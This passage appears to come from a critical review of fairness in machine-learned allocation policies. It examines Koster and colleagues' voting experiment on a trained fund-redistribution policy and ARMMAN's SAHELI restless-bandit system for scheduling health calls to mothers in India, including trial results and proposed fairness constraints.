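When inequality was greatest, most players preferred the liberal egalitarian rule to the trained policy. Koster and colleagues pooled the two most unequal cases, where the trained policy won 47.4% of the vote, and concluded that there was no reliable difference. Their test was one-sided, so it could detect a win for the trained policy but not a loss. But differences of a few points in the table mean little. When everybody starts with 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay exactly the same, yet the trained policy won 60% against one and 65% against the other.

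### How the policy treated richer and poorer players

The trained policy mostly paid players according to the share of their coins that they contributed, which moved money from the richer player to the poorer ones. But players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. These referees were less willing to give the richer player a low payout, and rewarded poorer players less for contributing most of what they had. 62.4% of players voted for the trained policy over the human referee.

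Poorer players cast three of every four votes, so a policy could win 75% of the vote even if every richer player rejected it. A total of 54% could mean that 60% of poorer players and only 36% of richer ones supported the policy. Koster and colleagues plot the two groups' votes separately, but their tables give only the totals. The data are public, so anyone can calculate each group's level of support.

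Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious here because the disadvantaged are the majority, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective.

The richer players also had some protection, because the others needed their money. In another experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a policy on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, this policy neglected the richer player and paid mainly the poorer ones. The richer players soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and 57.2% of all players voted for the original policy over this one. A minority with nothing to withdraw, such as a small language group that depends on a public service, would lack this protection.

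A vote for a policy is also weak evidence that someone accepts a compromise. In a questionnaire, the best predictor of a player's vote was which policy they thought would be better for them personally. Thinking a policy was fairer also predicted support, but less strongly. Players received their coins at random, and people may defend wealth they have earned more strongly. They were also paid at most £8 and did not know whether a person or a program was dividing the fund.

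*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the label "Democratic AI" and describes the method as "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". The criticism is fair, since the players never debated the rules or proposed their own. Koster and colleagues reject government by AI and present the method as a way to find policies for people to consider. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review, discusses similar uses of machine learning for auctions and taxes. A closer test of compromise would let players earn their starting coins and count the richer and poorer players' votes separately.

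### Calling mothers in India

ARMMAN, the Indian charity that sends recorded health messages to mothers, has run the best-documented service of this kind. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only a few mothers each week to encourage them to keep listening. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, a system that chose whom to call. It went into service in April 2022, covered more than 350,000 mothers, and was part of a project that ended in summer 2025.

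SAHELI treats the problem as a restless bandit, a set of small MDPs that keep changing whether or not anyone acts on them. Each mother is in one of two states, engaged or not engaged. She is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, which earns a reward of 1. The system predicts how likely she is to change state with and without a call. It then calculates her Whittle index, the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. Each week, health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

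This amounts to the total-reward rule, so it favours mothers whose behaviour a call is likely to change. Suppose neither of two mothers is listening. A call would raise one mother's chance of listening next week from 20% to 50%, and the other's from 10% to 20%. Based on next week alone, the system would call the first mother, although the second is less likely to listen without a call.

The predictions use age, education, income, phone ownership and preferred language, among other things, so SAHELI is in effect a group-conditioned policy. If calls work less well for mothers with little schooling, those mothers will tend to get fewer calls.

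### What the trials measured

The researchers tested the scheduling in randomised trials with mothers, which provide stronger evidence than the size of the service does. The first trial began in April 2021 and covered 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. In one group, the bandit method chose which mothers to call. In the second, mothers were called in order of enrolment, and the third received no calls. According to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), each of the first two groups received about 225 calls a week, and the callers did not know which group a mother was in.

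The outcome was the total fall in weekly listening since the start. Compared with no calls, the bandit method reduced this fall by 32% (p = 0.044), while calling in order of enrolment reduced it by 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between these two ways of choosing whom to call was less certain (p = 0.098).

A second trial, with three groups of 3,000 mothers, compared two ways of training the prediction model. One trained it to predict accurately, and the other, decision-focused learning, trained it directly to produce a call schedule that would increase listening. Without calls, mothers lost a total of 1,765 weeks of listening. Training for accuracy saved 181 of these weeks, and decision-focused learning saved 560. Each method used 1,800 calls, so decision-focused learning saved about one week of one mother's listening for every three calls.

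A third study tested whether the calls changed behaviour by randomly assigning 34,453 mothers to groups. Interviewers later completed 1,554 interviews with mothers the system had selected for calls and similar mothers in the control group whom it would have selected.

| Question | Score without call | Score with call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
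| Still taking calcium pills | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Knows the baby's birth weight | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues call all three improvements significant, but the result for iron does not meet the usual 5% standard. The survey also covered other questions, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. Only the result for birth weight would remain significant after a simple correction for testing just these three outcomes. Only about half of the survey calls led to a completed interview, and the mothers who were not interviewed may have behaved differently from those who were.

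### Who benefited, and what fairness would change

Verma and colleagues collected data on the mothers' income, education and language and used it to make the trial groups comparable, but they don't report results by any of these. The averages therefore don't show whether the poorest mothers gained as much as the others. The first trial was also too small to answer this well. Given its p-value, even if half the mothers had received all the benefit, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Other researchers can't always check either. Demographic details were removed from the ARMMAN data used for the simulations in *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022), which protects the mothers' privacy but makes a fairness audit impossible.

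*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) lists several fairness rules that researchers have proposed for restless bandits, including a minimum and maximum chance of being chosen, a turn for everyone within a fixed period, and a division between groups that maximises social welfare. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), inspired by digital health, aims for equal outcomes instead of equal numbers of calls. Li and Varakantham (2022) report in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that their fairness constraints did not significantly reduce solution quality in experiments.

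That finding may not carry over to ARMMAN if the rule guarantees every mother a call. The first trial had 225 calls a week for about 7,700 mothers, so calling each mother once would have taken 34 weeks. Guaranteeing each mother a call every 34 weeks would use all the calls and turn the schedule into a rotation, much like calling in order of enrolment, which had little measurable effect.

A guarantee for groups leaves health workers more choice about whom to call. If a language group makes up 10% of mothers and is guaranteed at least 10% of the calls, health workers can still call the mothers in that group who are most likely to benefit. Kim and colleagues found one policy that scored well on ARMMAN data under every welfare rule they checked, so a fairer rule may reduce the total benefit only slightly. They tested the policy by replaying the data, and only a trial could show whether mothers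 would respond as predicted.

None of the trials asked mothers whether they accepted the way the system chose whom to call. The increase in listening shows that the calls helped, but mothers who never got one may not have known that others did. To find out, ARMMAN could use the transplant study's method, describing two schedules to mothers from each language and education group, telling them how many in each group would keep listening under each schedule, and asking which they would choose.
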